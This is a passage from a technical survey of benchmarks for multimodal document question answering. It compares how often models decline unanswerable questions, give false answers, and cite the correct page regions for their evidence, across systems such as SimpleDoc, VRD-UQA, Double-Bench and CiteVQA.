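| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 41.5 | 20.2 | 42.8 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.1 | 11.1 | 69.2 | 28.2 | 20.6 |

GPT-4o gave answers to about four out of five unanswerable questions. Gemini declined to answer most of them, and these correct refusals account for about half of its accuracy.

The F1 scores also allow a rough estimate of how often each model declined when it should have answered. Gemini was right on about 17% of the answerable questions. Its F1 of 20.6% then implies that about 26% of its attempted answers were right, so it must have attempted roughly 550 questions, of which about 70 were unanswerable. By this estimate, it declined more than 40% of the answerable questions. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives about 3%. Both models are now old, but the comparison shows why a score on unanswerable questions means little without the score on answerable ones.

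### Whether fewer pages make abstention easier

SimpleDoc, which filters candidate pages by their summaries and can search again, did far better on these questions than its baselines. Jain and colleagues ran all the systems below with the same reader, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and adapted two methods designed for text, Chain-of-Notes and Plan\*RAG, to page images.

| System | One evidence page | Several evidence pages | Unanswerable |
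|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleDoc | 70.8 | 39.2 | 67.4 |
| MDocAgent | 68.7 | 42.9 | 45.4 |
| M3DocRAG | 58.6 | 30.6 | 22.5 |
| Chain-of-Notes | 49.6 | 21.7 | 50.0 |
| Plan\*RAG | 54.9 | 25.4 | 23.9 |
| Gold pages | 72.6 | 55.5 | 77.5 |

SimpleDoc led MDocAgent by 4.3 points overall, and all of that lead came from unanswerable questions. The two were level on answerable questions because SimpleDoc did slightly better when one page held the evidence and slightly worse when several did. With a smaller reader, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SimpleDoc scored 62.1% on unanswerable questions, compared with 33.5% for MDocAgent and 8.7% for M3DocRAG.

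The table doesn't consistently support the idea that a model declines more readily when it has less irrelevant material to draw on. SimpleDoc's reader, which received only about three pages per question, fits this idea, but MDocAgent read 12 pages and correctly declined twice as often as M3DocRAG, which read at most six. In the last row, the reader presumably received no pages for unanswerable questions, since these have no gold pages, and it still answered more than a fifth of them.

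A simpler explanation is that SimpleDoc labels a question "not answerable" by default when the search runs out of rounds. In the third round, the reader was still requesting more pages for 97 questions. SimpleDoc correctly declined about 150 unanswerable questions, so the default could account for up to 97 of those refusals, although some of the 97 questions surely had answers and were mislabeled.

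Training can also improve abstention in a model that sees the whole document. *InSight-doc* presents a model without a retriever that starts from a low-resolution view of every page and zooms in on regions. The paper defines the hallucination rate as the share of unanswerable questions that the model answers. On long documents, training cut this rate by more than 40% while accuracy rose. Practice in declining is a likely cause, since about 21% of the worked examples in the training data and 45% of the reinforcement learning questions had no answer. The low-resolution view may also have helped by shortening the input.

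### How VRD-UQA turns an answerable question into an unanswerable one

A question about something the document never mentions may be easy to reject. A question that fits the document except for one wrong detail is harder, and people make such mistakes too. In *Benchmarking Visual LLMs Resilience to Unanswerable Questions on Visually Rich Documents*, Napolitano, Cagliero and Battiloro (2026) built VRD-UQA, a benchmark of such questions. They altered answerable questions from DUDE and MP-DocVQA, two collections of multi-page documents, in four steps.

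1. Software finds the entities in the question and sorts them by type: numbers, times, locations, parts of a document (such as "table") and miscellaneous.
2. It replaces one, two or three of them with entities of the same type from the same document.
3. A language model rewrites the result as natural English and keeps the replacements.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash checks the new question against each page, and the researchers discard it if any page answers it.

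One original question asks which holidays in 2009 had the most people killed while driving. The software finds two expressions of time, "holidays" and "2009". Because the document also mentions 2011, the software replaces "2009" with "2011", and it replaces "holidays" with the vaguer "timeframe". The rewritten question is "Which timeframe in 2011 had the most people killed while driving?" Every part of it matches something in the document, but the document doesn't answer it. A model that overlooks the year will probably give the answer for 2009.

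Most of the 2,176 altered questions were still answerable, and 593 remained after the check. Human reviewers agreed with about 97% of the verdicts they examined.

#### Page-level and document-level accuracy

Each model reads the document through a sliding window of one to three consecutive pages and answers the question at each position. The correct response is always "No answer". Page-level accuracy is the average share of windows with the correct response. Document-level accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right in every window.

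Suppose the model reads a six-page document one page at a time, and the document doesn't contain the answer to the question. The model responds "No answer" on five pages but names a holiday on the sixth. Its page-level accuracy for this question is 5/6, or 83%, but its document-level score is zero. One false answer is enough to mislead a user who has the model check every page, even if the model correctly refuses on all the others.

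The chance of at least one lapse rises quickly as documents get longer. If a model were right on 90% of pages and its lapses were independent, it would get through a ten-page document without one only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The table gives the results for all 12 models in percent.

| Model | DUDE, document | DUDE, page | MP-DocVQA, document | MP-DocVQA, page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
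| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.9 | 75.4 | 58.1 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.3 | 78.6 | 39.4 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.0 | 83.5 | 49.0 | 88.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 40.1 | 71.7 | 35.7 | 70.8 |
| InternVL3 78B | 32.6 | 78.1 | 21.9 | 81.8 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 28.9 | 68.0 | 32.5 | 79.6 |
| InternVL3 9B | 26.7 | 71.3 | 24.1 | 78.2 |
| Ovis1.6 9B | 24.1 | 67.4 | 21.7 | 79.2 |
| o3 | 23.9 | 66.3 | 16.3 | 73.8 |
| Molmo 7B | 23.0 | 55.4 | 34.0 | 78.0 |
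| GPT-4.1 mini | 21.4 | 63.8 | 26.4 | 77.5 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 7.0 | 24.8 | 3.7 | 21.1 |

Even the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, gave a false answer somewhere in the document for about 40% of questions. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, did so for 76% on DUDE and 84% on MP-DocVQA. Larger models were not reliably better, as the 78-billion-parameter InternVL3 did better than the 9-billion one on DUDE but slightly worse on MP-DocVQA.

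On DUDE, the measures ranked the two Qwen models differently. The 7B model was right on more pages, but the 72B model got through more documents without an error, so its errors must have been concentrated in fewer documents. Qwen's lead over the other model families may be slightly inflated because Qwen models helped build the questions. A Qwen2.5 language model rewrote them, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the models tested, captioned the figures from which the software took some of its replacements.

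A retrieval system queries the model once, with a few selected pages, so the model doesn't need to pass this test on every page. But the selected pages are likely to be the difficult ones. A retriever would favor a page that mentions both 2011 and road deaths, and Napolitano and colleagues found that models had the most trouble when the substituted detail appeared on the page they were given. Page-level accuracy averages over many pages that have little to do with the question, so it probably overstates how well a model would do on retrieved pages.

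Models detected replaced locations and numbers more reliably than replaced parts of a document, such as "table" in place of "figure". They also did worse on pages with more visual elements. The effect of the number of replacements is less certain. On DUDE, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's document-level accuracy fell from 58.8% with one replacement to 26.7% with three, but the scores for three replacements appear to rest on only about 15 questions. On MP-DocVQA, which has more questions with three replacements, accuracy fell from 61.3% to 57.6%.

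#### Warnings and extracted text

Napolitano and colleagues significantly improved document-level accuracy by warning models in the prompt that the question might have no answer. Adding the page's extracted text also generally helped, and doing both worked best. The text could make it easier to confirm that a page has no figure for 2011, although the researchers didn't test why it helped.

Accuracy fell consistently as the window grew from one page to three. Because the model and the questions stay the same, this is better evidence than SimpleDoc's result for the claim that extra pages make a model more likely to invent an answer. It covers only very small inputs, though, and doesn't show what happens between five pages and a hundred.

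The reported scores cover only unanswerable questions, so a model that wrote "No answer" every time would get 100% on both measures. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a warning helps a model notice the wrong year or simply makes it decline more often.

### When the retriever misses the page: Double-Bench

In the second case, the answer exists but the reader never receives it. *Are We on the Right Way for Assessing Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Double-Bench, a benchmark on which this happens often. It has 5,168 questions about 3,276 documents in six languages. The retriever must search all 72,880 pages instead of a single document, so it misses more often than in the experiments described so far.

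Language models, mainly GPT-4o, wrote the questions. About half (2,500) are single-hop, meaning they can be answered from one page. The rest are multi-hop and link two or three facts. For example, answering one might require identifying an organisation from a clue and then finding a detail about it.

Shen and colleagues compared four systems, each of which retrieved five pages:

- M3DocRAG retrieves page images and passes them to one model.
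- MDocAgent passes text and images to several specialised agents.
- ViDoRAG uses agents that can repeat their steps before answering.
- ColQwen-gen, a simple reference system, pairs a ColQwen2.5 retriever with GPT-4o.

GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 to 10. A score of at least 7 counted as correct, a score of 3 or less as incorrect, and anything in between as partly correct. Evidence counted as found when the five pages included at least one evidence page for every step of the question. The table gives percentages of all questions.

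| System | Evidence found | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDocAgent | 68.8 | 64.5 | 12.6 | 22.9 |
| ColQwen-gen | 79.5 | 60.4 | 13.5 | 26.1 |
| ViDoRAG | 68.2 | 53.6 | 13.8 | 32.6 |
| M3DocRAG | 60.8 | 45.1 | 12.1 | 42.8 |

MDocAgent is the most accurate of the four and M3DocRAG the least. But the last column presumably combines false answers with refusals, since a refusal doesn't match the reference answer. Shen and colleagues separated the two and found that M3DocRAG answered a smaller share of questions when it had the evidence, but reliably declined when the evidence was missing. MDocAgent and ViDoRAG were more accurate when they had the evidence, but they tried to answer nearly every question with or without it.

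The table gives some independent support for this account of MDocAgent. MDocAgent gave correct or partly correct answers to 77.1% of questions, although retrieval succeeded for only 68.8%. It therefore answered at least 8.3% of all questions correctly or partly correctly without complete evidence, which is more than a quarter of the questions on which retrieval failed. M3DocRAG's share of incorrect answers (42.8%) is close to its share of failed retrievals (39.2%), which is consistent with frequent refusals.

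#### Correct answers without the evidence

A capable model can answer some questions at least partly even when retrieval fails. Without any documents, GPT-4o answered 10.9% of single-hop questions correctly and another 74.8% partly correctly. It answered a larger share of multi-hop questions fully correctly, at 19.7%.

One multi-hop question asks which disease an entity's programs aim to prevent. It describes the entity as having launched its first nationwide public service campaign in 1980, and the disease as caused by vitamin A deficiency and leading to blindness in children. The model gave the correct answer, xerophthalmia, with a note that it hadn't identified the campaign. One step of the reasoning therefore has no support, but the description of the disease was enough to answer the question without it.

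Answers of this kind may be common. GPT-4o answered 53.8% of multi-hop questions correctly when given the gold pages and about 53% when given the five pages retrieved by ColQwen2.5, even though retrieval had missed the evidence for at least one step in about 30% of these questions. The comparison is loose because the two settings used different prompts and may have presented the pages differently. Still, the small gap is hard to explain unless GPT-4o often reached the right answer without the full evidence.

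#### How often over-confidence leads to hallucination

The 2025 preprint adds that overconfident systems often produce speculative or entirely hallucinated content when the evidence is missing. The conference version, *Are We on the Right Way to Assess Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), omits this sentence, and neither version's text gives a rate. The claim is plausible, since a system that attempts nearly every question must fail on many that it can't answer. But some of MDocAgent's incorrect answers surely came from misreading pages that did contain the evidence.

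Over-confidence is also probably not a fixed property of these systems. Jain and colleagues found the reverse ranking on MMLongBench-Doc, where M3DocRAG declined only 22.5% of unanswerable questions and MDocAgent declined 45.4%. One possible reason is that irrelevant pages on MMLongBench-Doc come from the right document and concern the right company or experiment, whereas a failed search on Double-Bench can return pages from unrelated documents, which a model can reject more easily. The prompts and reader models may differ too. To find out whether a system will decline unanswerable questions, developers should therefore test it on the documents it will search.

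### Separating refusals from false answers: FATHOMS-RAG

*FATHOMS-RAG* (Hildebrand, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) scores refusals and false answers separately. It asks 93 questions about eight research papers on AI, and every question can be answered from the papers' text, tables, images or a combination of these.

Correctness is the share of required phrases that appear in the reply. If a question asks for the three additive primary colors and the reply names only red and green, correctness is 2/3. A separate classifier labels the reply as a statement or an abstention. It converts the reply into a vector and copies the label of the nearest example in a small hand-labeled set. A statement with correctness below 1 counts as a hallucination.

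The table gives results for three commercial models and for three open models in a text-only retrieval pipeline, which passed each model the three best-matching chunks of text.

| Model | Pipeline | Correctness (%) | Hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | text-only retrieval | 19 | 75 |
| gpt-oss 120B | text-only retrieval | 30 | 44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | text-only retrieval | 32 | 54 |
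| GPT-4o | company's own service | 71 | 31 |
| GPT-4.1 | company's own service | 79 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | company's own service | 82 | 21 |

Llama 3.3 was slightly more accurate than gpt-oss, but its hallucination rate was 10 percentage points higher. Every reply is a fully correct statement, a hallucination or an abstention, so the two columns also give a minimum abstention rate. That minimum was 26% for gpt-oss (100 − 30 − 44), 14% for Llama 3.3 and 6% for Gemma.

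The contrast is sharpest on questions about images, which the text-only pipeline discarded before the search. Gemma and gpt-oss both scored 7% on correctness, so accuracy alone would rate them as equal. But Gemma hallucinated on 86% of these questions and gpt-oss on 36%, so gpt-oss must have declined to answer more than half of them.

This measure can both overcount and undercount hallucinations. It counts an incomplete answer, such as "red and green", as a hallucination even if everything in it is true. It also misses correct answers that came from memory, because it doesn't compare the reply with the retrieved text. A small human check also found two replies from the text-only pipeline that the classifier had labeled as statements even though they included a note that the excerpt didn't contain the answer. Such errors would overstate hallucination for the models that decline most often.

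The commercial models' lead doesn't show that their retrieval was better. They could process images and tables, which the text-only pipeline didn't use, and the companies don't disclose how their services search a file.

### What makes a model decline

In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a refusal shows that a model noticed the missing evidence. They changed the instruction but kept the image and question the same. They used general images rather than documents, and a third of their 900 questions were subjective or philosophical, so the refusal rates themselves don't apply to long reports.

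One instruction was to refuse if the image didn't provide enough evidence. Another was to refuse requests that "should not be answered", but it gave no reason. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model refused, with the instruction placed before or after the question.

| Model | No instruction | Evidence, before | Evidence, after | General, before | General, after |
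|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 | 40.9 | 33.3 | 55.3 | 47.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 | 65.4 | 57.3 | 57.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 | 65.0 | 79.9 | 56.2 | 62.0 |

The general instruction raised refusals substantially in every model, and in the smallest model it worked better than the instruction about evidence. A higher refusal rate therefore doesn't prove that a model recognises missing evidence better. The same doubt applies to the gains from warnings in VRD-UQA.

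Moving the evidence instruction after the question also changed refusal rates, lowering them by about 8 points in the two InternVL models and raising them by 15 in Qwen. Across all the instructions tested, moving one changed whether a model answered or refused on 14% to 24% of the questions, even where the overall refusal rate barely changed. A gap of a few points between two systems' abstention scores on a benchmark could therefore come from the wording or layout of their prompts.

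Further training on example responses had a stronger effect, raising refusals to between 88% and 95% without any instruction. But in the smallest model, up to 31% of replies combined refusal language with an attempted answer. A reply such as "The report does not say, but it was probably 12%" is hard to score as an abstention or an answer, and a user may well remember only the 12%.

None of these models refused a simple request to describe an image, so they had not learned to refuse everything. But this easy test doesn't show whether they would refuse difficult questions that the image does answer.

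*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026), which also uses general images, argues that models answer unanswerable questions because of expectations they learn from text and because training rewards an answer whether or not the image supports it. If so, a model may answer the altered road-deaths question because questions of that form normally have answers.

### The cost of declining

A system that declines every question never invents a figure, but it is useless. Its score on a benchmark depends mostly on how many of the questions have answers.

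| Benchmark | Questions without an answer | Score of a system that always declines |
|---|---|---|
| VRD-UQA | all | 100% at page and document level |
| MMLongBench-Doc | 20.6% | accuracy 20.6%, F1 zero |
| Double-Bench | none | 0% correct |
| FATHOMS-RAG | none | correctness near 0%, hallucination 0% |

*From Knowing to Abstaining* pairs 926 unanswerable questions with 926 answerable ones, so a system that always declined to answer, or never did, could get at most half of them right. This balance makes it easier to see how often a cautious system declines answerable questions. None of the long-document benchmarks described here has equal numbers of each.

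Some systems avoid much of the trade-off. SimpleDoc declined to answer far more of the unanswerable questions than MDocAgent did, without losing overall accuracy on the answerable ones, and InSight-doc reduced false answers while raising accuracy.

The penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed can be used to compare a more accurate system with a more cautious one. A rough calculation on Double-Bench can use the assumption most favorable to M3DocRAG, that all of its incorrect answers were refusals and all of MDocAgent's were false. MDocAgent answered 19.4 percentage points more of the questions correctly and, under this assumption, would have given false answers to 22.9% of them. Leaving partly correct answers aside, M3DocRAG would score higher only if the penalty for a false answer were more than 19.4 / 22.9, or about 0.85, of the credit for a correct one. Any less favorable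 assumption would raise this threshold. One false number could easily do more harm than that to someone extracting figures for an audit, but probably not to someone who only wants to know which pages to read.

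## Correct answers with wrong citations: CiteVQA

Tests of abstention separate refusals from false answers, but they don't check whether a correct answer points to its evidence. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests this by requiring a model to attach a bounding box, a rectangle around the evidence, to each part of its answer.

CiteVQA appeared in May 2026 and has 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs in English and Chinese. The documents average 41 pages and come from seven fields, including finance, medicine and law. About half of the questions concern a single document. For the rest, the model receives several documents, and 22% of all questions need evidence from more than one document.

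### How the benchmark finds crucial evidence

Models did nearly all of the work of building the benchmark.

1. A parser, MinerU, divides each page into elements. An element is a complete paragraph, table, figure or note.
2. A model such as Gemini 3 Flash works as an agent and collects elements from different pages that together could support a question.
3. A model writes a question and answer from this evidence. It follows templates that the researchers drew from real questions, 138 of them for finance alone.
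4. Another model tries to answer from the collected evidence, and the researchers drop the question if it fails. They also drop questions that Qwen3-VL-235B can answer without any document.
5. The researchers mask one element at a time and ask a model to answer again. If it can no longer answer correctly, the masked element is crucial evidence.

Suppose the question is how much a company's solar capacity grew between 2022 and 2024. The collected evidence is a table on page 12 with the 2022 figure, a paragraph on page 31 with the 2024 figure, and a photo caption about solar panels. The model can't work out the growth if either the table or the paragraph is removed, so both are crucial. The caption is supplemental because the model can answer without it.

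This procedure misses evidence that appears twice. If two of the collected paragraphs both gave the 2024 figure, the model could answer with either one masked, and neither would count as crucial. Ma and colleagues discard a question if no single element is crucial. The masking also covers only the collected elements, so the 2024 figure might still appear elsewhere in the report. A model that cited that other passage would have good evidence, but its box would not match the reference box.

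### Scoring the boxes and the answer

CiteVQA compares each cited box with an annotated one by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It counts an IoU of 0.5 or more as a match. For example, if two boxes of 100 by 100 units are offset sideways by 30 units, they share 70 × 100 = 7,000 square units and together cover 20,000 − 7,000 = 13,000, so their IoU is 0.54 and they match. With an offset of 40 units, they share 6,000 and cover 14,000, and the IoU of 0.43 is too low to match.

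Each response gets three scores. Recall is the share of crucial elements that the model's boxes match:

recall = crucial elements matched by a cited box with IoU ≥ 0.5 / all crucial elements

A model judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, gives the other two, each from 0 to 5. For relevance, it looks at the cited regions, cropped from the page, and rates how well they support the answer. For answer correctness, it compares the answer with the reference. Strict Attributed Accuracy (SAA) then combines all three into a pass or a fail:

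SAA = 1 if answer ≥ 4 and (relevance ≥ 4 or recall ≥ 0.6), otherwise 0

In an invented example of scoring an answer to the solar question, each page measures 1,000 by 1,000 units. The table on page 12 runs from (100, 200) to (900, 600), and the paragraph on page 31 runs from (100, 700) to (900, 800). The model gives the right growth figure and cites two boxes.

- On page 12, its box runs from (100, 250) to (900, 600). It lies inside the table and covers 280,000 of the table's 320,000 square units, so the IoU is 0.875 and the table counts as matched.
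- On page 31, its box runs from (100, 760) to (900, 860), which is too low. It shares 32,000 square units with the paragraph, and together they cover 128,000. The IoU is 0.25, which is too low for a match.

Recall is 1/2, below the required 0.6. The answer scores 5, so whether the response passes now depends on relevance. If the boxed part of the paragraph includes the 2024 figure, the judge may give relevance a 4, and the response passes. If the figure is outside the box, the judge should give 2 or 3, and the response fails.

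The example also shows a weakness of IoU. The box on page 12 scores 0.875 even though it cuts off the top of the table, where the column headings usually are. Without those headings, a reader couldn't tell which column is 2022.

### Twenty models, and the gap between answers and citations

Ma and colleagues tested 20 models. The table gives results for ten of them over all questions. The last column shows what share of the pages with crucial evidence the model cited, regardless of where it drew the box on the page.

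| Model | Answer score | SAA | Relevance | Recall, elements | Recall, pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0 | 83.6 | 66.0 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 65.4 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 | 67.5 | 31.0 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 47.0 | 59.8 | 27.4 | 90.3 |
| Seed2.0-Pro | 81.3 | 44.1 | 54.9 | 28.5 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.5 | 33.7 | 56.6 | 18.2 | 69.3 |
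| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 | 35.3 | 11.3 | 57.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69.8 | 20.2 | 35.0 | 11.6 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 | 25.0 | 7.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2 | 7.5 | 14.7 | 1.0 | 31.1 |

GPT-5.4 had the best answers but ranked third when the citation also had to be correct. Qwen3.6-Plus answered about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its SAA was less than a quarter as high. The best open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 22.5.

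The answer score is an average mark out of 5, multiplied by 20 to put it on a 100-point scale, whereas SAA is a share of questions. Subtracting the second column from the first therefore doesn't give the share of questions that got a correct answer with a failing citation. GPT-5.4's 87.1 is an average mark of about 4.4. If the judge gave only whole marks, between 68% and 100% of its answers reached the passing mark of 4, so between 9% and 41% of the questions got a correct answer with a failing citation.

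Most of the stronger models were much better at citing the right page than at locating the evidence on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited 90% of the right pages but matched only 27% of the crucial elements. Its citations would still work well for a reader who only needs to know which page to open, but those of Qwen3.6-Plus would not, because it missed half of the right pages.

Citation has been improving quickly. SAA rose from 47.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 33.7 for GPT-5.2 to 59.0 for GPT-5.4. Newer models may well score higher.

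Part of the gap between open and commercial models may come from image resolution. The GPT models received full-resolution pages and the Gemini models read the PDFs directly, but most open models received pages of at most 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. When Ma and colleagues halved the number of pixels for Qwen3-VL-235B, its answer score fell from 72.3 to 66.8, while its SAA fell from 22.5 to 11.8. Locating the evidence therefore seems to depend more on resolution than answering the question does.

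### What goes wrong in the failures

Low scores might only mean that models draw boxes badly. To find out, Ma and colleagues sorted the failed responses into four groups.

- **Wrong answer:** the answer scored below 4.
- **Wrong page:** the answer was correct, but the boxes were on the wrong page or the model gave no box.
- **Wrong element:** the page was right, but no box had much overlap with a crucial element.
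- **Imprecise box:** the model found a crucial element but drew the box badly.

Imprecise boxes caused only 1% to 5% of failures, depending on the model. Wrong pages and wrong elements together caused 35% to 52%, and wrong answers caused the rest. If GPT-5.4 falls within these ranges, it answered roughly 15% to 23% of all questions correctly but with a failed citation. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models actually cite the wrong evidence, which they call attribution hallucination.

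The 1% to 5% range understates the importance of box drawing because its denominator includes responses with wrong answers, which would fail wherever the box was. Among responses that failed despite a correct answer, imprecise boxes account for about 2% to 13%.

The line between a wrong element and an imprecise box is also debatable. A box counts as a wrong element if its IoU is below 0.3 and it shares less than half the area of the smaller box. Two 100 by 100 boxes shifted by 60 units have an IoU of 0.25 and share 40% of their area, so this would count as a wrong element, though many people would call it a badly drawn box. The problem is worse for paragraphs because they are wide and flat. A three-line paragraph takes up perhaps 4% of the page height, so a box that sits 4% too low misses it completely. Some of the "wrong elements" are therefore probably the right paragraph with the wrong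 coordinates. Wrong pages are harder to attribute to the scoring, except where the model gave no box.

### Gold pages and gold documents

Ma and colleagues also measured how answers change when a model has less to search. They gave four open models either only the gold pages of a single document or only the one relevant document out of several. The table gives answer scores.

| Model | Whole document | Gold pages | Several documents | Gold document |
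|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 79.3 | 84.6 | 73.1 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.3 | 79.9 | 67.6 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.2 | 75.2 | 58.4 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.0 | 71.1 | 53.3 | 66.7 |

The average gain was 4.0 points from the gold pages and 9.2 from the gold document. The 4.0-point gain is close to what the strongest models gained from gold pages in VELD-QA.

Ma and colleagues see this as a hint that better attribution would improve models' answers. But the experiment changed the pages, not the models' ability to cite, so it more directly estimates what perfect retrieval would add. The paper reports only answer scores for these runs, so it is unclear whether the citations also improved.

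### Whether a wrong box means an ungrounded answer

A wrong box doesn't prove that the model ignored the evidence. In one of the benchmark's examples, models had to give the hourly rates for two roles in each optional year of a contract. GPT-5.4 gave all ten rates correctly, starting at $170 for the technical lead, and named the right table in its text. But its box marked a different price table, where the first rate is $145. The model almost certainly read the right table, so its answer was grounded and only the attribution failed.

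How often models give correct answers with wrong citations depends partly on whether they can express locations as coordinates. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, tested this by having models support their answers with short verbatim quotes instead. A parser divides the document into blocks, and a retriever cites the block that best matches each quote. The pages, questions and scoring stay the same.

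The table shows their results on 719 single-document questions from CiteVQA. The last two columns give the share of correct answers that failed on citation.

| Model | Recall, coordinates | Recall, quotes | Failed citation, coordinates | Failed citation, quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3 | 39.9 | 97.0 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 1.3 | 34.9 | 92.1 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.0 | 25.9 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
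| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.1 | 46.9 | 82.1 | 40.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.3 | 29.9 | 95.9 | 48.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.8 | 44.5 | 87.1 | 38.6 |

Quoting cut the failures by about half in most of the models, so much of what CiteVQA counts as attribution hallucination in open models comes from the answer format. When Liu and colleagues moved each coordinate box to the best-fitting block on its page, recall reached only 5% to 24%, so the neat shape of the parser's blocks is not the main reason for the failures.

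The prompt in CiteVQA may have made coordinates even harder to get right. Its sample answer gives a table caption a box 14 units wide and 306 tall, and its boxes for a paragraph and a table are also tall and narrow. These shapes suggest that someone swapped the horizontal and vertical coordinates, and a model that copied the pattern would put its boxes in the wrong place. Liu and colleagues kept the prompt unchanged, so their coordinate scores may be affected too. Gemini 3.1 Pro still matched two thirds of the crucial elements using this format.

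Even with quotes, 39% to 65% of correct answers failed on citation, so the citation format does not explain all the failures. Depending on the model, only 15% to 40% of the quotes exactly matched the text of a block. The retriever also returns a block for every quote, so even an invented quote gets a box around plausible-looking content.

#### A right box is not proof either

Liu and colleagues also searched for the evidence without the quotes, using only the question and the model's finished answer. This found 33% to 43% of the crucial elements, and for three of the six models it worked better than searching with the quotes. So a model can presumably also find evidence after it has an answer, by remembering or guessing a figure and then looking for a passage that contains it.

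Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They distinguish correct citations, where the source supports the statement, from faithful ones, where the model actually relied on the source. In their experiment on text retrieval, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the work with an added control and found a much lower rate, about one citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. Training search agents with rewards for correct answers did not lower the rate.

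Neither study used page images, so the rates don't carry over to CiteVQA, but the distinction still applies. A pass on SAA means the answer is right and a user can check it against the cited region. It doesn't establish that the model got the answer from that region. Showing that requires evidence from outside the answer, such as what happens when someone removes the region.

### Questions and verdicts that come from models

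Borchmann and colleagues' warning about generated questions also applies to CiteVQA, because Gemini models helped collect its evidence and took the first two places on SAA. This could be a coincidence, since Gemini 3.1 Pro also had the highest recall by a wide margin, but a benchmark with evidence chosen by people would be a better test.

Experts who audited 200 samples rated the quality of the evidence at 4.91 out of 5. However, when Liu and colleagues checked the 987 single-document questions against the PDFs, they had to drop 268. For 131 of these, the PDF was available but the annotated text was not at the marked location. Some of those files may have changed since they were annotated. If the errors were there from the start, they would have lowered recall for every model.

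The judge has a large role in SAA. Questions have about 1.6 crucial elements on average, and when a question has only one or two, a model must match all of them to reach a recall of 0.6. GPT-5.4's average recall was 31.0, so it matched every element on at most 31% of questions, yet it passed on 59.0%. Unless many questions have three or more crucial elements, close to half of its passes came from the judge's relevance score alone.

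This is partly what Ma and colleagues intended, because a model may cite a good passage that the masking missed. The judge's average scores were also close to those of human experts. But the rule also allows a response with an incomplete citation to pass on the judge's score. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly calculated how far a material's energy gap widens, but its boxes matched only half of the crucial evidence. The judge gave a relevance score of 4, and the response passed. Readers who want a measure that doesn't depend on the judge can use recall, although it counts some good citations as wrong.

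SAA also doesn't penalize citing too much. A model that boxed every element in a document would satisfy the recall condition nearly every time, but its citations would be useless. Liu and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they trained Qwen3-VL-8B to quote better evidence. SAA rose from 22.4 to 33.8, but the number of regions cited per answer also rose, from 2.1 to 4.6. When they cut the citations back to the original number, the trained model's lead in recall disappeared. The judge did rate the longer evidence lists as more relevant, so the extra citations were not just padding.

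### Citing regions after retrieval

CiteVQA gives models whole documents, so it tests how well they cite but not whether retrieval improves their citations. Two earlier projects built citation into retrieval systems.

In *VISA*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) gave a model screenshots of three candidate documents and asked it to answer a question, identify the document that contained the answer and draw one box around the evidence. In 20% of cases they removed the right document, and the model had to reply that there was no answer. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the reference box was at least 0.5, the same threshold as in CiteVQA. Without training on the task, Qwen2-VL-72B answered 60.4% of the Wikipedia questions correctly but placed only 1.5% of its boxes correctly.

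Training helped a great deal. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 54.2% on boxes and 65.2% on answers when it received only the right document. Its scores fell to 37.7% and 41.8% on the same questions when it also received two other documents. Some of that drop may come from needless refusals, because the model had also learned to reply "No answer". The skill transferred poorly, as a model that had learned to cite scientific papers placed 0.2% of its boxes correctly on Wikipedia pages.

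Ma, Zhuang and colleagues examined 50 errors. In 43 the box was around the wrong section, in 4 it was misplaced, and in 3 it marked a unit of the wrong size, such as one cell of a table. The breakdown in CiteVQA is similar.

*FinRAGBench-V* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) contains about 112,000 pages of financial documents and 1,394 questions. The model received a retriever's ten highest-ranked pages and cited both pages and regions. A model judge decided whether the citations supported the answer. For GPT-4o on the English questions, the cited pages supported 90.0% of the answers and the cited regions only 54.2%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 89.6% and 20.4%. As in CiteVQA, the models were much better at finding the page than at marking the relevant region on it.

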